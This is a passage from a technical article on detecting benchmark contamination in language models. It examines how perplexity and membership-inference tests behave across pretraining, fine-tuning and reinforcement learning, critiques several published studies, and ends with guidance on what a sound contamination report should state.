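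The probe can detect memorisation only if the training data contain the published answer. A model trained solely on renumbered copies would memorise other answers and might show no gap. Lan and colleagues found that the probe still detected a mixture of three paraphrased and three renumbered copies (39.2% against 28.6%), but they did not test renumbered copies alone. They argue that a model that does equally well on new numbers has learned to solve the problem, so its benchmark score is not inflated.

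The probe also works on models that return only text. Without visible reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered 38.0% of MATH-500 and 32.9% of the renumbered copies, for a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, for a confidence of 0.55. Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data, since a two-point gap on 500 problems is consistent with either no memorisation or a little.

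## How later training changes the signal

Chat and reasoning models are trained in several stages, and a benchmark problem can leak into any of them. Only some stages directly raise the probability of the text that a perplexity test scores, and later stages can weaken the trace of an earlier leak.

### What each stage trains a model to predict

Pretraining raises the probability of every token in a text, including the question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses questions paired with answers written in advance. Its loss usually covers only the answer (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026, *WildTrace*), so the question is only context. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need a written answer. The model produces several answers, a checker marks them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

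GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and the question has almost no effect. The model isn't trained to predict the published question or solution in either case, so a problem can appear in RL data many times while its perplexity barely changes.

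Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which often comes between SFT and RL, trains on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, but both answers can still be unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues measured how detectable the data from each training stage is. They trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 2.15 million question–answer pairs with SFT, 260,000 preference pairs with DPO and 170,000 prompts with RL. For each stage and subject, they compared 250 training examples with 250 held out from the same dataset. The table gives the AUCs for two of the four subjects.

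| Stage | Perplexity, maths | Perplexity, general questions | Min-K%++, maths | Min-K%++, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.537 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.758 |
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.504 | 0.544 |
| RL | 0.530 | 0.475 | 0.545 | 0.491 |

With groups of this size, an uninformative test usually scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so none of the DPO or RL results in the table is clearly better than guessing. Perplexity's result for SFT maths data isn't either, so RL did not remove a signal there that SFT would have left. The amount of data probably matters more. When the team ran SFT on 20,000 examples, a test based on the model's uncertainty about each token had an average AUC of 0.927. With a million examples that included the same members, the average fell to 0.517.

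Models can still sometimes reproduce RL training data word for word. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO, the RL method GRPO derives from. Some reproduced training questions exactly, along with the correct solution. The paper calls this counterintuitive because PPO's objective is not to make the questions likely. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could already complete many MATH-500 questions without this training, so some of the reproduced questions may have come from pretraining.

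### Fresh data after a leak in pretraining

In the MATH experiment, a single copy of the test set pushed almost every model's loss below the floor for clean data. That copy made up a much larger share of the training data than it would in a large training run. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so one copy was about 0.2% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.02% for the largest. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, it would be 0.000014%.

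The floor is also a weak benchmark for released models because it comes from small models trained on general web text. A model trained on a lot of mathematics could get below it without any leak.

Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the number of copies fixed and trained for up to 16 times as long on new web text. Loss on the test set fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies now made up a smaller share of the data. Extra training began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Extra training therefore brings the losses of clean and contaminated models closer together, which makes it harder to set a threshold between them.

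Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the test loss of models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, left it unchanged at ten copies, and raised it at more than ten. But on test problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by up to 2.8 nats. The models had become better at predicting MATH-style text while losing part of what they had memorised. An evaluator with access to checkpoints could use this pattern to test whether a model has trained on a benchmark, since fine-tuning on similar problems should not normally raise the benchmark loss of a model that hasn't.

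### Reinforcement learning after a leak in fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can weaken the signal much faster than fresh pretraining data does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied benchmark leaks before and after a model becomes a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

For the earlier leak, they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly of competition maths and science. A stronger model wrote a reasoned answer to each question. They put three copies of each question-answer pair into an SFT set of 11,866 examples and trained for five epochs, so the model processed every leaked pair 15 times. They then trained it with GRPO on unrelated maths problems and ran ten contamination tests along the way.

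An outside evaluator would not have the reasoning text used in training, so most of the tests scored eight answers from the model itself for each question and averaged the results. The table gives the mean AUC over the six benchmarks.

| Test | Before RL | 64 RL steps | 110 steps | 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.563 | 0.508 |
| Min-K% | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
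| Ratio to a reference model | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.718 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.497 | 0.492 |

Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so their individual AUCs are noisy. OlympiadBench, the largest with 674, shows the same decline, from 0.692 to 0.493 for the loss test.

The usual perplexity test would have missed this leak even before RL. The loss test had an AUC of 0.522 when applied to the questions instead of the answers, as one would expect if SFT had trained only on the answers.

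The benchmark scores stayed inflated after RL on clean problems. Before RL, the leak raised average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%. After RL, the contaminated model scored 45.6%, and a model trained on clean data at both stages scored 40.5%. Wang and colleagues report a remaining gain of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after RL with a clean model that had no RL. The gain over the clean model that also had RL is 5.0 points, so RL removed less than half of the inflation.

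Wang and colleagues attribute the closing gap in loss between leaked and unseen questions to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO. Forgetting does not seem to explain it, since four more epochs of SFT on clean data did not hide the leak. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved outside a set range in the direction of the update. Correct answers to unseen questions vary more in loss, so clipping suppresses more of the unusual ones and leaves the typical ones to determine the update. On this account, the loss on unseen questions falls further than the loss on leaked ones, and the gap closes.

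One experiment tested the effect of clipping by comparing RAFT with RAFT++. RAFT is a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers without clipping, and RAFT++ adds clipping.

| Training after the leak | Clipping | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.755 |
| RAFT | No | 0.775 |
| RAFT++ | Yes | 0.576 |
| RAFT++ | No | 0.744 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.613 |
| GRPO | No | 0.733 |

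This supports the explanation better than the accompanying proof does. The proof assumes that RL uses the benchmark questions themselves and that training on one prompt does not affect another. Under those assumptions, RL on unrelated problems would leave the benchmark's loss unchanged, yet the experiment found its largest effects in that setting. The comparison is also flawed, because runs lasted 64 steps or until just before the model collapsed. If the runs without clipping were the unstable ones, they may have had less training. RAFT's longer run is somewhat reassuring, since the AUC of the reference test was 0.820 after 156 steps, compared with 0.718 for GRPO.

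For the later leak, the team fine-tuned four finished reasoning models only on leaked questions with reasoned answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but the loss test's AUC was only 0.55 to 0.63, even though no RL followed that could have hidden the signal. The models had become more confident in their answers to leaked and unseen questions by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to reason about such problems and did not memorise particular answers. The tests could not have settled this, though, because they scored freshly written answers. The loss on the actual training answers might have shown a clear gap, but only the developer could measure it.

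Results on fixed text suggest that RL does not always erase an earlier signal. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, whose post-training ends with RL, on members and non-members matched so closely that a word-count classifier did no better than chance. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K problems from the middle of training, but 0.59 on texts other than curated maths problems. On the larger OLMo 3 model, five of the tests averaged 0.99 on GSM8K.

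The results differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because Shi and colleagues scored the training text itself. RL can make a model equally confident in all its own answers while leaving the probability of a memorised passage high. Each GSM8K member also appeared about six times in the training data.

The same study found an AUC of 0.90 for GSM8K problems taken from the RL data, which seems to contradict *WildTrace*. But OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K problems before RL, so the signal may come from that earlier training. Zhang and colleagues controlled the training data from SFT onwards and found almost no signal for the RL stage.

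### Problems used only in reinforcement learning

Adding benchmark questions only to the RL data may have little effect on the benchmark score, at least in a short training run. Wang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 39.7% with the questions added and 40.5% without them. An evaluator may still want to know whether the questions were in the RL data.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked for the answer in a model's internal activations. Their method is a contrast test that uses edited questions but doesn't score their probability:

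- GPT-4o mini writes several similar questions with every number changed, then blanks out the same kind of key information in the original and in each copy.
- The method records the average activations at every layer and measures how far they move when the information disappears. It compares the original's shift with the shifts of its copies, in both size and direction.
- It also rewords the blanked questions and measures how much the activations vary. The final score combines all three measures as deviations from the values for known clean problems.

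The team tested three open models trained with RL on maths. For each model, they used 30 olympiad-style problems from its RL data as members and 30 problems from AIME 2026 as non-members. The table gives the AUCs.

| Test | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

In each column, the AUCs for perplexity and Min-K% add up to 0.99 or 1.00, as they do at the later checkpoints of Eurus and LIMR. The most likely reason is that the two tests ranked the problems almost identically, but the team read one of them in the wrong direction. Low perplexity suggests membership, and so does a high Min-K% score, which is the average log-probability of the least likely tokens. If the team did reverse one test, Min-K% did about as well as perplexity.

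With 30 problems in each group, an uninformative test would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of cases. LaRA's result on Eurus and all three results on Olmo fall inside that range. LaRA's 0.80 on LIMR is well above it, but its lead over perplexity's 0.73 is small for samples of this size.

Gwak and colleagues also tried other edits in place of the blanks, including renaming one variable, changing one number and adding an irrelevant sentence. AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across the edits. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but they tested too few problems to tell whether one edit works better than another.

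The generated questions have faults as well. The prompt for renaming asks for a noun such as "widget" in place of a letter, yet in the printed example the supposedly renamed question has the same letters as the original. Another example changes the numbers in a geometry problem. Point A turns about B through an acute angle θ to A′, and B then turns the opposite way about A′ through the same angle to B′. This gives

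AB′ = AB × √(5 − 4 cos θ)

so AB′ cannot be shorter than AB. The original has AB = 1 and AB′ = 4/3, which gives cos θ = 29/36. One generated copy has AB = 2 and AB′ = 5/4, which is impossible. If a model's activations respond differently to impossible questions, the comparison with the original will pick up that difference too.

The bigger problem is that the two groups come from different sources. The members include school-level exercises, such as finding by what percentage $8.50 exceeds $5.50. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model listed for Eurus, solved 8 of the 30 members within five attempts but only 1 of the 30 AIME problems. It also assigned a higher probability to the members' answers. A difference in source can have a large effect on perplexity tests. When Zhang and colleagues compared general questions with maths problems, none of which their model had trained on, a perplexity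 test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949.

Gwak and colleagues also tested LaRA on two sets of synthetic puzzles in which members and non-members came from the same source. The puzzles come from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), which built a benchmark by adding only some of each dataset's items to a model's RL data. LaRA's AUC was 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus, so its signal does not seem to come entirely from the choice of problems. They did not test perplexity on these puzzles. The closest available comparison is *WildTrace*, where perplexity had an AUC of 0.530 on a random split of the RL maths data, so differences between the sources of members and non-members may account for much of perplexity's 0.68 and 0.73 here.

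## What a perplexity score shows about training data

People who find a suspiciously low perplexity usually want to draw a conclusion about a benchmark result. The argument that takes them there has four premises:

1. The model predicts this text unusually well.
2. It would not do so if it had not trained on the text.
3. What it trained on was this text, not a common template or an edited copy.
4. Training on the text raised the model's benchmark score.

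Each premise can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. Perplexity directly measures only how well the model predicts the text, so the other premises need separate evidence.

### Unusual compared with what

The choice of comparison texts can change a result about as much as exposure does. Nik Khah kept twelve famous lines fixed as members and changed only the non-members. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss test had an AUC of 0.83 against one-word edits of the same lines and 0.94 against modern sentences of similar length written for the study. The median loss was 1.90 nats per token for the famous lines, 2.69 for the edits and 3.57 for the modern sentences. The gap between the two AUCs is only a rough estimate because the test used just twelve lines, but its direction is unsurprising, since a suspect text looks more unusual when the comparison texts resemble it less.

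Banaei and colleagues used matched pairs of documents, which allow a much closer comparison. On these pairs, the plain average log-probability had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527. They conclude that such scores mainly rank documents by how surprising they are. A fair comparison would therefore set an olympiad inequality against other olympiad inequalities of similar age, length and notation, since almost any of them would look strange next to a set of school word problems.

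### The score without training

Even a fair comparison shows only that a text stands out among other texts. Concluding that the model trained on it requires knowing what its score would have been otherwise. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot find this out for a large commercial model. They imagine a developer who flips a coin to decide whether to delete a collected text before training. The false positive rate is the probability, over the randomness of training, that the test flags the text when the developer did delete it. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model many times with a training set and recipe that the developer keeps secret.

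Evaluators measure the share of other unseen texts that a test flags, which is easier to measure than how often it would flag a particular text if the model had not trained on it. The two rates can be very different. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without a certain text has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 makes no mistakes on the other texts but wrongly flags this one half the time. In a more ordinary case, a competition problem made of stock phrases may have a low loss for any model trained on a lot of competition maths, so the test could flag it nearly every time while flagging only 5% of unseen problems overall.

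Many evaluators use texts published after the model's training data ended as their unseen texts, but these differ from older texts in ways unrelated to training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published evaluation sets. On all eight, a simple method with no access to the model did better than the best reported membership test. On the Wikipedia set described earlier, checking whether every date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of training texts at a 5% false positive rate, against 43.2% for the best test that used a model. On a set of research papers, guessing that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of training papers with no false positives.

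Narrowing the gap in time between members and non-members only partly solves the problem. Another set compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a template for a conference with a deadline that month. At a 1% false positive rate, a list of telltale words caught 2.7% of members, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best membership test. Zhang and colleagues add that a narrow window can test only texts from just before the cutoff. If the developer collected that source a year before the cutoff, none of those texts were in the training data.

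An author could compare a model's perplexity on a published text with its perplexity on unpublished drafts. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so its perplexity may be lower even if the model never trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages use the name. Well-known competition problems have the same difficulty, because forum threads and textbooks repeat their numbers. An unpublished, renumbered copy is therefore a poor comparison for the original, even if the model never trained on the benchmark file.

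The matched pairs also let Banaei and colleagues measure how much related text distorts the error rate. For each document, they divided the gain over the reference model by its standard error. If unseen documents had no gain on average, a cutoff of 2.33 would flag 1% of them. It flagged 48% of them, because training on similar documents had raised their scores. Using unseen documents from each source to set a separate threshold for that source gave much better results for some kinds of text. At a 1% false positive rate, the reference test detected 52.0% of StackExchange posts and 5.5% of full research papers.

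Zhang and colleagues want proof that would convince a judge. They accept membership tests for less demanding uses, such as selecting candidates for a check that takes more resources. Deciding which benchmark to replace is closer to these uses. An approximate false positive rate is good enough for that decision if a higher rate would not change the conclusion.

### From a flag to a probability

The odds that a text is a member are the probability that it is divided by the probability that it is not. A flag from a test multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two rates:

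odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

A test that catches 13% of members at a false positive rate of 5% is 13/5 = 2.6 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. Such a test would have an AUC of about 0.64 if its scores followed normal curves of equal width, and many of the perplexity results for mathematics are lower than that. If an evaluator thought beforehand that a problem had a 10% chance of being in the training data, the odds were 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 2.6 to 9, which is a probability of 2.6/11.6, or about 22%, so the problem is still more likely to be absent than present.

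If the actual false positive rate is 10%, the ratio is 1.3 and a flag raises the probability of membership from 10% to about 13%. The table gives the probability after a flag for other starting probabilities, assuming the test catches 13% of members.

| Probability before the flag | False positive rate 5% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 22% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
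| 50% | 72% | 57% | 50% | 39% |

At a false positive rate of 13%, the flag does not help determine whether the text was in the training data. At higher rates, the flag makes membership less likely, although the evaluator would read it as evidence of membership.

The prior probability that a model trained on a set of problems matters as much as the test result. It may be above 50% for a benchmark that has been public for years and copied by hundreds of websites, and below 1% for problems from a competition held last month.

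The ratio also depends heavily on the setting. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a test that caught 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate on a small fine-tuned model, GPT-2. A flag from that test would raise the probability that a document is a member from 10% to 88%. Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% at the same false positive rate when the model had seen each member once in pretraining. With the 3.8% result, under 1% of flagged documents are members if 0.2% of the candidates are, 17% if 5% are, and 79% if half are. Banaei and colleagues also tried to list individual members with at most 5% of the list wrong, but with the plain reference test they could not name a single document, even when half the candidates were members.

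Perplexity, Min-K% and the zlib ratio all use the same token probabilities, so if one wrongly flags a text, the others are likely to flag it too. Running several of them therefore adds less evidence than running independent tests would. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.6, would multiply the odds that the text was in the training data by 6.76, raising a 10% probability to 43%.

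### Evidence with a known error rate

An evaluator does not have to estimate the false positive rate if chance decided what the public version contains. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses random marker texts. Before publishing a page, its owner draws a string at random from a large set and hides it in the page's code. Later, the owner ranks the model's loss on that string against its loss on the strings that were not drawn. If the model did not train on the marker, the string is equally likely to have any rank, so

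false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and the owner claims a match if the marker is among the k with the lowest loss. With a nine-digit number there are a billion possibilities, and a place among the lowest thousand would happen by chance at most once in a million times.

The guarantee holds because nobody quotes a hidden random string, so publishing it does not influence other pages. The string can be hard to detect, however, since a model that trained on the page once may have kept almost nothing of it. The owner also has to add the string before the developer collects the data, and a developer who strips hidden code from web pages will remove it. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which spread a random signal through the choice of words, but a maths problem leaves little freedom in its wording.

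Number substitution would let benchmark authors do something similar. They could write eleven versions of each problem with different numbers, publish one at random and keep the other ten private. Because the choice was random, a model that never trained on the problem would have exactly a 1 in 11 chance of giving the published version the lowest perplexity. With ordinary rewrites, that probability is only an assumption. In a benchmark of 100 problems, the published version would have the lowest perplexity about nine times for such a model, and the probability of this happening 20 or more times is about 0.0006. A positive result would not show whether the model trained on the benchmark file or on a forum thread that copied the problem. Most existing benchmarks can't use this method, since their authors chose the numbers to work out neatly rather than at random.

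Many existing benchmarks do have one arbitrary feature, which is the order of their items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use it in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for the published order. The evaluator joins the questions into one long text, scores it, shuffles the questions m times and scores each shuffled version. The p-value is

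p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1)

With 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01. A second version of the test avoids this limit by dividing the benchmark into 50 blocks, shuffling within each block, and testing across the blocks whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffled order. Each comparison uses the same questions in both orders, so unusual variable names and awkward numbers can't bias the result.

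Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The block version of the test did not detect the three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For the sets that appeared ten times, the p-values were below one in a billion. Detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

They then tested released models on GSM8K and got p-values of 0.594 for Llama 2 7B and 0.507 for Mistral 7B, which give no evidence of contamination. Yet the Mistral models were less accurate on the newly written GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Both results can hold because the order test detects contamination only if the questions kept their original order in the training data. Shuffling fine-tuning examples, which is common, removes this signal, and rewording the problems or generating similar ones can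 remove it too.

The test also requires a benchmark's items to be in arbitrary order. Competitions often put easy problems first, and Fu and colleagues doubt that coding and reasoning tasks meet this requirement. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the MMLU test files because their test flagged models that could not have been contaminated. For the other benchmarks, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, and found nothing significant. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle the items before release and announce that they have done so.

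Long verbatim reproduction is the remaining option, and plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits already rely on it. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound on its false positive rate, the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a reproduced passage has 50 tokens and the model had two equally plausible choices at each, there are about 10¹⁵ continuations, so even after 100 prompts the probability of a chance match is about one in ten trillion. In mathematics, the count should leave out any token that the algebra determines. Completing a question is therefore better evidence than completing its solution, because a model can reproduce a worked solution by solving the problem but can't derive the numbers in a question from its first few words.

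### This text or a copy of it

Even if a model was certainly exposed to some version of a text, it may have trained on a syndicated, renamed or renumbered copy instead of the text in question. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag samples that resemble the training data but were not in it. They describe how a company accused by an auditor in court could respond by showing how often the test is wrong on such samples.

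*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 200 news articles that existed in slightly different versions. The researchers fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on different selections of the texts. They set the threshold of LiRA, a test that compares models trained with and without a text, to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles when no other version was in the training data. At that threshold, LiRA flagged 99.7% of absent articles when another version was in the training data. A flag multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 when no other version was present. When one was present, it multiplied them by 1.00, which means it gave no evidence about whether the exact article was in the training data.

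Removing near-duplicates before training did not solve the problem. The team deleted copies that shared most of their five-token sequences and retrained. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the loss test still flagged 92% to 99% of absent articles that had less similar copies left in the training data. When those copies were paraphrases that shared almost no sequences with the original, the rate was 10%. A renumbered maths problem keeps long stretches of the original, so it should cause far more false positives than a complete rewrite. These rates come from fine-tuning, where even one exposure left a strong trace. Near-copies should cause fewer false positives in pretraining, where tests barely detect exact copies.

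Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the real false positive rate:

real rate = (1 − π) × F₀ + π × F₁

Here π is the share of absent texts that have a near-copy in the training data, F₀ is the false positive rate for texts with no near-copy, and F₁ is the rate for texts that have one. For the loss test in their main experiment, F₁ was 88% at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate. If 6% of the absent texts have a near-copy, which seems a modest share for a popular maths benchmark, the real rate is 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 88%, or about 10%. That is double the intended rate, which is enough to halve the 2.6 in the odds calculation.

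An evaluator who knows about the copies can allow for them by training reference models that include them, but only with a nearly complete list. In a test with eight other versions of each text and a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the actual rate was 70% when the evaluator knew one of those versions, 19% with two and 6% with four. A stricter threshold also reduces false positives, but the test then catches far fewer true members. On the news articles, it cut the worst-case false positive rate from 88% to 5%. The share of true members caught fell from 34% to zero when no other version was in the training data, and from 99% to 17% when one was.

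Another response is to change the definition of a member. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that exact matching is brittle and counts a sequence as a member if the training data contains a near-verbatim version of it. Under that definition, most of the 99.7% are correct. Duan and colleagues also call for rethinking membership, after finding that tests treated lightly edited members as non-members even when the edited versions might reveal just as much.

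The new definition needs a rule for what counts as near, and the choice of rule matters for mathematics. One common rule requires a shared sequence of seven tokens. The renumbered copy of the five-variable problem keeps "a + b + c + d + e =", so it counts as the same text, although its answer is different. In the renamed copy, the longest sequence the conditions share with the original is something like "= 8 and", so it might not count as the same text, although the mathematics and the answer are unchanged. A rule that compares meaning would probably count both copies as near, along with many problems that are only on the same topic.

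Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that membership tests remain unreliable under such rules. They assume someone can plant text where a developer will collect it, and they try to change a test's result without changing whether the target text counts as a member. For a non-member, they add passages that fall outside the rule but affect the model as a near-copy would. For a member, they replace its near-copy in the training data with another that still satisfies the rule but leaves little trace in the model. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 target texts, with one replacement for each member and ten planted passages for each non-member.

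| Rule for counting a text as a member | AUC of the reference test, no planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.625 | 0.022 |
| Shares a seven-token sequence | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Similar meaning, by an embedding model | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| Small edit distance | 0.642 | 0.337 |

An AUC near zero means that the test ranked almost every non-member above almost every member. Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that the sum of a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on tampered data can't exceed a quantity that approaches zero as the planted text becomes more effective. An attacker can therefore make a test that works better on clean data perform worse on tampered data.

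Deliberate planting is probably rare for maths benchmarks, the tests were weak even before any planting, and the team did not test pretraining. The attack works because rules based on shared sequences or meaning do not pick out exactly the texts that lower a model's loss on the target. Those rules can also miss accidental copies, so the experiment still matters for honest evaluators.

### From exposure to a higher benchmark score

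Showing that exposure inflated a benchmark score also requires comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model that did not train on the text. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a single copy of a test set barely changed benchmark performance, which agrees with the controlled MATH experiment.

Definitions can exaggerate the effect here too. Fu and colleagues call a dataset partially contaminated if the training data contains at least one of its items, and fully contaminated if it contains all of them. One leaked question out of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions makes the benchmark partially contaminated, but it can raise the score by at most 0.08 percentage points directly. More generally, if a share m of the questions leaked and the model would have solved a share a of those anyway, then

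direct gain ≤ m × (1 − a)

If a tenth of a benchmark leaked and the model would have solved 80% of those questions without the leak, the leak can raise its score by at most two points. A model that already solves 95% of GSM8K could gain at most five points if the whole test set leaked. These limits exclude indirect gains on other questions, such as from learning a solution method.

Evaluators sometimes compare accuracy on low-perplexity and high-perplexity questions and treat the difference as a measure of how much memorisation inflates the score. That comparison is unreliable, because problems with standard wording are easier to predict and often easier to solve. Comparing accuracy on the original questions and on renumbered copies of equal difficulty is a better check.

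### When the score is ordinary

With most published tests, an ordinary perplexity on a problem is only weak evidence that the model did not train on it. The test that catches 13% of members leaves 87% of them unflagged, along with 95% of non-members. The odds that an unflagged text is a member are therefore multiplied by 0.87/0.95, or 0.92, which lowers a probability of 10% to 9.2%. Training is even harder to detect if the model saw only a variant of the problem, or saw the problem only in reinforcement learning.

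Even text repeated many times in the training data may not produce a visible signal. Nik Khah tested sentences from novels with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the loss test's AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the training data, 0.59 for 10 to 99 copies and 0.57 for 100 to 999. Nik Khah also compared how well two families of models predicted the same sentences when one family had more copies in its training data. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between extra copies and lower loss was only about 0.08 in magnitude. These sentences were short, and longer passages contain more tokens for a test to measure.

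The trace of a text also fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 points during training. Those inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted in the last sixth kept 82%. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was higher then. These two trends nearly cancelled, so the forgetting was almost undetectable from the final model alone. A different learning-rate schedule could leave early texts much harder to detect. Later supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning removed only about a tenth of the average remaining effect.

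A negative result is evidence against exposure if the test would probably have detected it. With 13 matched pairs, the collection test of Banaei and colleagues misses real exposure only 20% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate. A negative result from such a test multiplies the odds of exposure by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so a probability of 50% becomes 17%. Oren and colleagues use similar reasoning to suggest that the released models are unlikely to have seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. Both conclusions apply only to exact copies.

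### What a sound report should state

A reader can judge a claim about contamination only if the evaluator gives enough detail to test each step:

- The exact text that the evaluator scored, including whether it covered the question, the solution or both. Total loss and token count should accompany the perplexity, because a new name can change the number of tokens.
- The variants, how the evaluator made them and what each one preserves. Scores from a model that predates the benchmark help to separate the effect of wording from the effect of memory.
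- The controls, where they came from and how well a classifier with no access to the model can tell them from the suspect texts.
- The error rates at a threshold chosen in advance, on text of the same kind. Liu and colleagues recommend separate rates for four cases, with the text present or absent and near-copies present or absent. The evaluator should also state how many models and benchmarks the test covered, since one result in twenty will reach p = 0.05 by chance.
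- The claim itself, whether it concerns the exact string, some version of the problem, memorisation or an inflated score. If evaluators cannot rule out near-copies, Liu and colleagues advise them to make no claim about the exact text, though they can still report exposure to some version of it.

A report on the five-variable competition problem might look like this, with invented figures. The model's perplexity is 2.72 on the published question and between 3.2 and 4.7 on ten renamed copies. An older model, released before the competition, scores 7.39 on the published question and between 7.9 and 8.7 on the copies, so its preference for the published wording is much weaker. The gap between the two models is large enough for the evaluator to flag the problem. The same threshold flags 40 of 100 problems from an open model's known training data and 6 of 100 newly written ones. If the evaluator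 starts with a 50% probability that the model trained on the problem or a close copy, the flag raises it to 87%. The evaluator reports that the model probably did so, and makes no claim about the exact string or the benchmark score.
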